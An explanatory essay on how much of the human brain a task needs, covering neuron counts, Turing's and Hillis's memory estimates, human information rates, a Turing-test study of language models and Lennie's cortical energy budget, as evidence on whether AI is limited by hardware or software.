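# How much of the human brain does a task need, and what does the answer say about machine intelligence?

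## What does it mean to say that a task needs only part of the brain?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) often start from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The brain can do everything that a human-level machine would have to do, so the estimate gives a rough idea of how much computing power would be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated when available computers would match a whole brain. Other writers have objected that the whole brain is too high a standard, because a person who plays chess or follows a conversation uses only a small part of it. The computer scientist Alan Turing made a version of that argument about memory in 1950, and the computer designer Danny Hillis made another in 1988, in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden*.

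### The argument in three steps

1. A person who does a given task uses only a small part of the brain.
2. A machine that does the same task therefore needs only the computing power of that part.
3. Computers already have that much power, or soon will, so the thing that is missing is software.

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. AI faces a *hardware bottleneck* if a lack of affordable computing power holds it back, and a *software bottleneck* if enough computing power exists but the right programs or learning methods do not. The third step is the claim that the bottleneck is software.

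In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy judged that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would probably be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance, given the right software. If a task uses 1 percent of the brain, then by the second step of the argument it requires 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, does up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so a team that had one and still couldn't get it to do the task would have to conclude that the problem was in the program.

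A task that needs only one percent of the brain could still take a lot of computation, because the uncertainty about the brain's total is greater than a factor of a hundred. Open Philanthropy thought it unlikely, with a probability somewhere below 10 percent, that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, but did not rule it out. One percent of that is 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 25 times the speed of Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost around a billion dollars.

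The second step also assumes that 1 percent of the brain provides 1 percent of its computing power. And it concerns only one task, while a human-level machine would have to do all of them. Computers have an advantage over nervous tissue here because they can load one program after another onto the same chips, so a computer needs only enough speed for what it is doing at the moment. But its memory must hold the programs for every task, so the argument is easier to make about speed than about storage.

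The difference between running a system and training it also complicates the third step. A finished system's *running compute* is the number of operations per second it needs in use, and its *training compute* is the total number of operations its developers use to teach it. Training means running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. Open Philanthropy notes that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. A laboratory can therefore have ample hardware to run a human-level program but too little to produce it, in which case it lacks the software because it lacks the hardware.

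### Neurons, synapses and regions

Neurons are the brain cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Most of this signaling happens at synapses, the junctions where a spike in one neuron affects another. The human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and, by the usual estimate, 86 billion neurons.

That figure is recent. For years textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, the other main type of cell in the brain. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) recounts that when the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked senior colleagues in 2007 where those numbers came from, none could name an original source. By then her group had developed a way to count neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into a uniform liquid, which BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* calls "brain soup", and count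 the neurons' nuclei in it. This avoids the problem that thin slices of brain differ greatly from one another.

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually associate with thought, has most of the brain's mass but less than a fifth of its neurons. The shares below come from BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* and a companion entry on mass in the same Harvard database. The cell counts are Herculano-Houzel's, except the last, which is her total minus the other counts.

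| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Rest of the brain | about 1 billion | 1% | 8% |

A task that used only the cerebellum, but all of it, would use 80 percent of the brain by neuron count or 10 percent by mass. A task that used only the cortex, but all of it, would use 19 percent by neuron count or 82 percent by mass. The 82 percent includes white matter, the long fibres that connect one region to another. According to BioNumbers, the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of its neurons, makes up 42 percent of the brain's mass.

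The same problem arises for smaller parts of the brain. Open Philanthropy estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and notes that its share of volume, energy use or synapses may be larger. The factor for scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, to the whole brain is anywhere from a thousand to a million. For a forecast about computing power, the number of signals that cross synapses is probably a better guide than mass or neuron count, because Open Philanthropy's preferred estimate of the brain's FLOP/s starts from that number. By that measure, the cerebellum's share of the brain is smaller than its 69 billion neurons suggest, because most of them are granule cells with only a handful of incoming connections each, while a typical cortical neuron has thousands.

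The total of 86 billion neurons is in dispute. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that it rests on the brains of four men. Their counts average 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. The 95 percent margin of error on that average is 3.182 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, which gives a range of 73 to 99 billion. The one other study he could find that counted whole brains by the same method covered five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the gap. The brains in the second study were lighter and older, but within that study the heavier brains did not have more neurons.

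Roberto Lent, whose group made the second set of counts, defended the standard figure in a 2025 reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death and recommended caution in using such numbers. Counts for the cortex alone vary more. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies that averaged 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, with individual brains differing by a factor of two or more.

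Goriely is right about the statistics, and four brains are a small sample for one of the most cited numbers in neuroscience. But the dispute hardly matters for the argument about computing power. 61 and 99 billion neurons differ by less than a factor of two, while the FLOP/s estimates based on the neuron count are uncertain by factors of thousands.

### Five meanings of "part"

Even after we choose a measure, how much of the brain a task uses depends on what we count as "use". When a person reads a sentence aloud, for example, the eyes move along the line and the visual cortex picks out the shapes of the letters. Other areas of cortex recognise the words and plan their pronunciation. Motor areas, the cerebellum and the brainstem control the breath, larynx and tongue, while the reader listens to the result and corrects slips.

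One measure is the *active fraction*, the share of neurons firing strongly at the same moment, which is small for any task. Open Philanthropy's most plausible estimate is that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. At that rate, no more than 1 to 10 percent of neurons can fire in an average tenth of a second, and fewer still can fire strongly. But different neurons may fire during different syllables of a sentence, so the whole sentence can use more neurons than any one instant of it. A neuron that doesn't fire may also have received signals from thousands of others and stayed below its firing threshold, and a program that imitated it might still have to add up those signals.

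Brain scans measure the *task-responsive share*, the share of the brain whose activity changes measurably when a person does a task. For example, researchers scan volunteers while they read aloud and again while they do something simpler, such as look at a cross on a screen, and then map the places where the two recordings differ. The task-responsive share can be much larger than the active fraction, because a region can respond as a whole while most of its neurons are silent at any given instant. It also depends on the comparison. If the volunteers read silently in the second scan, much of the visual and language cortex no longer appears on the map, although it is as active during reading aloud as before.

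The *necessary share* is the share of the brain whose loss impairs the task. Neurologists infer it from patients with strokes or wounds. For reading aloud, it includes language areas of the cortex and small clusters of brainstem cells that control the tongue and breathing, though these clusters make up very little of the brain's neurons or mass. It can exclude areas that are active during a brain scan if the person still reads well enough without them. Hillis warned that such evidence is untidy because accidental damage rarely removes exactly one area, and one mental capacity may compensate for the loss of another.

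Hillis also imagined whittling the brain down to an essential core that could still think. For a given task, that core is the *sufficient share*, the share of the brain that could do the task without the rest. Adding up the necessary parts does not give the sufficient share. A person can lose either kidney and live, so neither is necessary, but the body needs at least one. Similarly, if two brain regions can each do a job, studies of damage to one region at a time will find neither necessary, yet the sufficient share must include one of them. Learning adds a further difficulty, because a fluent adult may need less tissue to read a sentence than a child needs to learn to read.

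Finally, the *computing equivalent* is the computing power used by a program that does the same job as a piece of brain, or as a person doing the task. Software on an ordinary phone can photograph a page and speak the words on it, so the figure for reading aloud must be modest. It is measured in FLOP/s rather than as a share of the brain, and it can't be found from brain scans or injuries. It also depends on how the job is described, since a human reader can usually explain afterwards what the sentence meant and simple text-to-speech software can't.

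Open Philanthropy compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge one knows is made of steel. One can work out a number of bricks that would surely carry the same traffic, but fewer might be enough, and it is unclear what it means to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Similarly, a working program proves that a certain amount of computing is enough, but doesn't show how much less might also have been enough.

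The first step of the three-step argument has to use the sufficient share, because a machine that copied only part of the brain would have to do the task with that part alone. The second step then has to convert that share into a computing equivalent. Evidence about the active fraction and the task-responsive share is much easier to collect, but it helps the argument only if the brain could do the task just as well without its less active parts.

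### The ten-percent myth

The popular belief that people use only 10 percent of their brains is false, and it differs from the claim that a single task needs only part of the brain. The neuroscientist Barry Beyerstein set out the evidence against the belief in 1999. Damage to almost any area impairs some ability, and scans show activity in every region, even during sleep. Unused cells tend to degenerate, but autopsies of healthy adults do not find nine-tenths of the brain wasted away. The brain also uses up to 20 percent of the body's energy while making up about 2 percent of its weight, and natural selection is unlikely to have preserved an organ that uses so much energy if most of it did nothing.

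The belief that people use only ten percent of their brains probably has several origins. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the psychologist William James told audiences that people realise only a fraction of their mental potential, which is a plausible remark about effort and education. By 1929 the *World Almanac* carried the claim that people use about ten percent of their brain power. In 1936 the broadcaster Lowell Thomas attributed the percentage to James in his foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Herculano-Houzel suggests another source, the old textbook ratio of ten glial cells to every neuron, which could lead readers to conclude that only a tenth of the brain's cells do any thinking. But her own group counted only about 85 billion non-neuronal cells of all kinds, roughly one for each neuron.

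The myth is that nine-tenths of the brain does nothing over a whole lifetime. The forecasting argument is about how much of the brain a single task needs, so it can be right even if every neuron is useful for something. A pianist may press six of the 88 keys in a chord and all of them over an evening. Most of the evidence against the myth therefore does not weaken the argument. Evidence that damage to any region harms some ability, for example, does not show that all such damage harms the ability to read a sentence aloud.

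## How did Turing and Hillis conclude that thought needs little of the brain's memory?

The earliest versions of the argument compared brains and computers by memory rather than speed. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and Hillis (1988) both estimated that a thinking machine would need about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and 10<sup>9</sup> bits is 125 megabytes, about the size of a minute or two of phone video.

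### Turing's estimate

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine needs no face, voice or hands because the interrogator sees only text.

Near the end of the paper, Turing asked how much memory a machine would need to play the imitation game well. The Manchester computer he was using had about 165,000 bits. Estimates for the brain ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and he leaned towards the lower end. He believed that only "a very small fraction" of this was used for the higher types of thinking, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, "at any rate against a blind man". This qualification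 matters because the interrogator compares the machine with a human opponent, and a sighted opponent could draw on a lifetime of remembered scenes. For comparison, he estimated the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

A memory of 10<sup>9</sup> bits is a tenth of the brain's storage if the brain holds 10<sup>10</sup> bits, and a millionth if it holds 10<sup>15</sup>. Turing preferred the lower totals, which put the fraction nearer to a tenth, and that is hard to call very small. Perhaps he meant 10<sup>9</sup> as a generous ceiling and thought the real requirement was much lower. Or he may have thought that the game takes more than higher thinking, since a player also has to chat about the weather and his childhood. He did not explain how he reached the figure, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

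Turing was even more optimistic about speed. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, because the parts of a computer that correspond to neurons worked about a thousand times faster than neurons do. But one such part can do the work of only about a thousand neurons, by taking them in turn, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons that work at the same time. The machines of 1950 were therefore fast enough only if the imitation game needs very few neurons at once, and he offered no evidence for that.

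Engineers in 1950 could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup> bits, so 10<sup>9</sup> seemed easily achievable. Turing therefore concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. At his rate, they would write about 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits, so he seems to have imagined them filling the whole store by hand.

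Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If so, most of the 10<sup>9</sup> bits would hold what the machine had learned, and the learning program would take up very little.

### Hillis's three ways of measuring memory

Hillis had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. He wanted to know how big such a system would have to be before intelligence could emerge from the interactions of its parts. He distinguished inherited intelligence, which determines what a person can learn, from acquired intelligence, which is what the person has learned. His storage estimate covers only acquired intelligence.

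One way to estimate the brain's memory was to count its synapses. Hillis took a figure of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> from another contributor to the same journal issue and assumed that each synapse could store several bits. He treated the result as an upper bound, since the brain might leave much of that capacity unused or use it inefficiently.

He also suggested estimating how much people know by testing them on samples. If someone recognises a third of the words drawn at random from a dictionary, they probably know about a third of all the words in it. Skilled players of twenty questions usually need almost all of their twenty yes-or-no answers to identify an object, so they must be choosing among roughly 2<sup>20</sup>, or a million, objects that both players know. These tests give lower bounds, because people know many things that no dictionary or parlour game covers.

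In his third method, Hillis multiplied the rate of learning by the time spent learning. In experiments with random syllables, people memorise at most about one "chunk" per second, and he assumed that a chunk contains less than 100 bits. Sixteen hours a day for twenty years is about 4.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. At 100 bits per second, a twenty-year-old who had never forgotten anything would know 4.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, which Hillis gave as "less than 50 billion". He knew of no evidence that people can commit more than a few bits per second to long-term memory. At two or three bits per second, the same calculation gives his final figure of about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, "plus or minus two orders of magnitude", or between 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> bits.

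Vision could mean that this estimate is too low. Hillis noted that the optic nerve carries more than a million times his 100 bits per second, and that the total would be much higher if the brain stored images directly, but he doubted that it does. The best evidence for direct storage came from a few people who could apparently memorise a square of 100 by 100 random dots in about five minutes, well enough to combine it with a second pattern into a three-dimensional image, but a few hundred bits would probably have been enough to pass that test.

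A machine also has to read its memory fast enough. Hillis guessed that human-level thought requires reading "large fractions" of a person's knowledge several times per second. He allowed for storage that is only 10 percent efficient, so that 10<sup>9</sup> bits of knowledge take up 10<sup>10</sup> bits of memory, and estimated that the machine must read about 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second. Conventional computers of the time read 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. The Connection Machine read about 10<sup>11</sup>, and Hillis admitted that the match was "not entirely coincidence".

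This guess fits badly with the idea that a task needs only a small part of the brain. Hillis thought that a person's knowledge is small but that thinking uses much of it all the time, so the machine needs little memory and a lot of speed. Most computers in 1988 had enough memory, or could have had it, but were at least a thousand times too slow. He conceded that most of the measurements were evidence against his guess. For instance, people take longer to recall an item from a longer list, which suggests that the brain checks items one after another. If thought in general works this way, the machine could be much slower.

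Hillis proposed reducing the brain's machinery, rather than its stored knowledge, to an essential core. Patients with damage to the area near the back of the head that combines the images from the two eyes have trouble seeing, but no obvious trouble thinking. He suggested assuming that all the machinery for sensing and moving is unnecessary for thought until someone shows that it is useful. Neuroscientists mostly study the parts of the nervous system closest to the senses and muscles, because experiments there are easier, and he suspected that this had led them to overrate those parts.

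But he also saw that blindness is weak evidence for this, because a blind person may use the brain's visual machinery for spatial reasoning, which would make it part of the core. The same caveat applies to Turing, who cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, to show that a machine could be educated without eyes. Her life shows that a mind can develop with almost no visual input, but she still had a visual cortex and may have relied on it.

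### How much people remember

Two years before Hillis's essay, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments to estimate how much people remember. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) based the estimate on measured rates of learning and forgetting, and on the amount of information people need for various memory tasks. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle described the experiments in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988). People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory counted. Scores from people who had never seen the material showed how many correct answers came from guessing. People remembered about two bits for each second of study, whatever the material.

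Over a lifetime that adds up to somewhat more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Landauer also estimated the vocabulary of Stanford students with a dictionary test and found that each word took 30 to 50 bits to store by its sound. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that all his methods gave estimates of the same order of magnitude.

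These results roughly support Hillis's figure, though Merkle thought them accurate only to within a factor of ten. They also leave out some kinds of memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. But they count against Turing's explanation of where the rest of the brain's storage goes. If visual impressions took up most of it, people should retain far more from pictures than from words, and in these experiments they did not.

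Mollica and Piantadosi made a separate estimate for language. For each part of the language, they asked how many possibilities a learner starts with and how many bits it takes to pick out the right one. For example, a three-word sentence can group its first two words together or its last two, so picking out the correct grouping takes one bit.

| What an English speaker has learned | How they estimated it | Best guess, in bits |
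|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 words at 2 bits each | 80,000 |
| Grammar | The correct structures of 111 varied textbook sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. That is just over 1 percent of Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> bits, so English would have fit easily in his store.

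Nearly all of the total comes from word meanings, which are also the hardest part to measure. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and allowed one bit per dimension. That may be enough to tell an accordion from other kinds of object, but it doesn't include everything a person knows about accordions, such as what they sound like or that an uncle used to play one. An interrogator in the imitation game can ask about those things too. The estimate also leaves out the customs of conversation and people's sense of which words are likely to follow which.

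Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are much larger. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound of about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses with about 5 bits each, enough for roughly 32 distinguishable strengths per synapse. The total is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 60 terabytes, which is near the top of Turing's range, though he preferred the bottom. At that size, 10<sup>9</sup> bits is about two millionths of the total, so this estimate fits his phrase "a very small fraction" better than the figure he favoured does.

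But the brain may store less than the upper bound. Synapses also process signals, and the brain may spread one memory over many synapses so that it survives the loss of a few. Merkle preferred Landauer's method because the existence of a synapse does not show that it adds to memory.

### Ten bits per second

People also act on little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They asked how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

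A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when copying random letters. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Record holders memorise binary digits at 5 bits per second and playing cards at 18. The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude, since the same survey lists 39 for speech and up to 45 for reading.

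A person who took in 10 bits per second for sixteen hours a day, and remembered all of it, would have about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits at the age of twenty and 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> at eighty. Both totals are within Hillis's range. They must leave out almost everything that reaches the eyes, because the light-sensitive cells that provide colour vision in one eye can transmit more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second.

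Zheng and Meister argue that very little of this leaves a lasting trace. They are sceptical of a 1970 report about a person who could memorise random dots, since this would require memorising about 100 bits per second and no supporting studies followed. Hillis probably had this kind of evidence in mind. They also consider unconscious learning. The visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly reorganised itself, but the kittens had learned only that lines fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about two bits of information.

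The brain's physical capacity alone could not settle whether it keeps a visual record, because estimates of how much visual information comes in differ so widely. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. Twenty years at that rate would be about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, some 80 times the upper bound for all the brain's synapses, so nobody can be storing it. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, puts the optic nerves at only 10<sup>6</sup> bits per second and estimates that 10<sup>4</sup> reach the layer of visual cortex that receives the signal. Twenty years at that lower rate would be about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which would fit easily. The case against Turing's store of visual impressions therefore depends on tests of what people remember.

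Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist thanked in the paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that the rate of 10 bits per second seemed to be a fundamental speed limit on conscious thought. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, also a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking.

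*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article about brain implants, explains that pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing to the rate, because neither changes the text. A machine that only exchanges messages can ignore such details, but a walking robot needs the small corrections that keep it upright.

A more serious problem is that the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the work needed to find it. Someone who is asked whether a 300-digit number is prime replies with one bit, however long the calculation takes. A chess player who picks one of thirty legal moves conveys about five bits, even after an hour's thought. Zheng and Meister present their result as a paradox for the same reason. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and they ask why the brain then needs billions of them.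 They can explain the large numbers in what they call the outer brain, which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, but not in the inner brain, which chooses what to do. Measurements of behaviour alone cannot show whether much of the inner brain is unnecessary or whether choosing ten good bits takes a great deal of hidden computation.

### The knowledge and the machinery that uses it

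The main objection to Turing and Hillis is that they estimated the compressed size of what a person knows, and a system that uses that knowledge may have to be far larger.

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. In the strict sense of information theory, a complete list of best moves would add no information to the rules. But no player could search enough positions to work out all those moves, or remember the complete list. Players instead learn many patterns that follow from the rules, because remembering them is faster than working them out again. These patterns take up space in the brain, even though they would add nothing to the total if the information were fully compressed.

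Hillis noted that facts which follow from other facts add nothing to the count, and that the most compact way to store knowledge is probably not the most practical way to use it. He allowed a factor of ten for this. Landauer suspected that the factor was much larger. He speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's hardware has far more capacity than it needs for storage. Hunter criticised Landauer's estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

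The upper bound from synapses is about 500,000 times the 10<sup>9</sup> bits that people seem to remember. If Landauer's speculation is right, some of the extra capacity lets a person recall a name from a smell, or notice that a story resembles one heard ten years before. A machine with 10<sup>9</sup> bits could then contain everything a person knows and still be unable to use it as a person does.

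Hillis's figure also leaves out inherited intelligence, which a builder of machines would have to supply. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, so 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits are enough to specify the inherited part of a brain and the rest of the body. But the brain that grows from this description has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Here too a short description produces a very large machine, and the length of the description does not show how much of the machine is necessary.

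Merkle was nevertheless optimistic. Landauer's figure suggested to him that people could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than they had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". He was using an estimate of human memory to argue that software is the bottleneck. He was right that counting synapses probably exaggerates what the brain stores. But his conclusion holds only if a machine can think with not much more memory than its knowledge takes up, and Landauer, whose number he used, suspected that it can't. The memory experiments are good evidence that people retain something like 10<sup>9</sup> bits, but only a working program can show whether a machine could think with so little memory.

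### Programs that pass the Turing test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He was right about the hardware, since an ordinary desktop computer in 2000 had roughly that much working memory. But no program passed a standard version of the test with a human and a machine side by side until the experiments that Jones and Bergen (2025) describe in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

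They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a human and a program for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The main programs were two large language models, artificial networks that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. In some games the models received only brief instructions, while in others the instructions also described a persona, a shy nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short messages and uses some slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, served as comparisons.

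After exclusions there were 1,023 games. The table shows how often interrogators mistook the program for the human.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

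Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the human. Both models with the persona passed in both groups. Passing is easier in a small study, because a real difference may not show up in a few games. But interrogators did reliably better than chance against ELIZA, so this study was large enough to detect at least some differences.

Turing's own threshold was lower, since a 70 percent chance of correct identification means that the program fools people 30 percent of the time. Both models reached this threshold overall even without the persona, though not among the students. ELIZA came within three percentage points of it on Prolific, and a program written for a 1960s computer must be far smaller than 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Many interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The stricter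 standard is better because a threshold that ELIZA nearly reaches is a poor measure of how much memory thought requires.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but Meta's model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. At 16 bits each, a common format, they take up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's figure. If the version in the experiment used only 4 bits per parameter, they would still take up about 1,600 times his figure.

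This doesn't prove that Turing's figure was too low, because the model was not built to be small. It contains a great deal of knowledge that no single person has, which was a handicap in this game. The model's persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge, and interrogators were more often right when they chose a witness as the human because it did not know something. A smaller program might therefore do as well. A network that fitted into 10<sup>9</sup> bits would have about 62 million 16-bit parameters, or one for every 6,500 in Meta's model.

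The games also tested thinking only lightly. The typical game contained eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Turing's examples, by contrast, included a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. Longer and harder questioning might require more memory.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later experiment in which a language model played the game in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges identified the model correctly at the end of 17 out of 36 games, chose wrongly in 16 and were undecided in 3. That met the standard for passing, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

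Even Meta's model, at 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, is only about 1 percent of the upper bound of 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits for human synapses. This gives some support to Turing's claim that the imitation game needs only a small fraction of the brain's storage, although his specific number has not been confirmed. The support is limited because the 1 percent compares the memory a program takes up with the most a brain could hold. If the brain's usable capacity were a hundred times lower, the model would need about as much memory as the whole brain.

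His claim about speed looks much worse. A network of this kind performs about two operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> in all, for each word or part of a word it writes. A nerve pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a part that works a thousand times faster could do a million operations per second. At that speed, a computer that did one operation at a time would take more than nine days to produce a single word.

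## How much of the brain is active during a task?

Firing uses so much energy that only a small fraction of the neurons in the cortex can fire strongly at once. Estimates based on this limit put that share, called the active fraction, at roughly 1 percent. Yet very sensitive brain scans have found responses to a simple task in more than 95 percent of the brain. Both results can be true, and neither shows how much of the brain the task needs.

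### The energy cost of firing

A resting neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in. During a spike, some of these ions flow back, and the pumps have to restore the balance. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. The spike also releases chemical messengers at the neuron's synapses. These let ions into the receiving neurons, whose pumps must then restore the balance there too.

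Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated this energy use for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They predicted that spikes account for 47 percent of the energy used in signalling, the effects on receiving neurons for 34 percent, and the resting voltage for only 13 percent. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, their estimate assumed that the average neuron fires four times per second.

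Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, applied their analysis in reverse to estimate how often neurons in the human cortex can fire on the energy available. Human cortical neurons have longer fibres than a rat's and more synapses, about 17,500 each by his estimate. He assumed that half of these synapses fail to pass on any given spike. On those figures, one spike uses 2.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Just over half of that energy goes to the effects on receiving neurons, 39 percent to carrying the spike through the neuron's own fibres, and 9 percent to releasing and recycling the chemical messengers.

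Lennie then worked out how much ATP is available for spikes. Each gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute, each molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, and the cortex weighs about 475 grams. Drugs that block the ion pumps cut energy use by about half, so the pumps must normally account for about half of it.

| Energy use in the human cortex | ATP molecules per minute |
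|---|---|
| Everything | 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Ion pumps | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Pumping to maintain resting voltages | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Pumping left over for spikes | 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The last line comes to 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> molecules per second. The pumping for one spike takes 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> molecules, which is the spike's total minus the 9 percent used for messengers. The cortex thus has enough for about 3 billion spikes per second. Lennie divided them among 19 billion cortical neurons and got an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

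Neurons active in a task fire much faster than the average of 0.16 spikes per second. In monkeys they can briefly reach 100 spikes per second. Lennie treated 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. Given the average, the share of neurons firing at that rate can be at most 0.16 / 50, or 1 in 312, and only if all the others are silent.

The limit applies to each moment separately. If a different 1 in 312 of the neurons fired strongly every 200 milliseconds, every neuron in the cortex could fire strongly within 62 seconds. A task that lasts about a minute could therefore use the whole cortex without exceeding Lennie's energy budget.

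### How reliable is the figure of 1 percent?

The weakest step in Lennie's calculation is the subtraction, because a small error in either large number greatly changes the result. If the pumps use 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the average rate falls from 0.16 to 0.02 spikes per second. If they use 60 percent, it rises to 0.30. Lennie also tried fairly extreme values that all allow more spikes, and got 0.94. At that rate, about 1 neuron in 53, or nearly 2 percent, could fire strongly.

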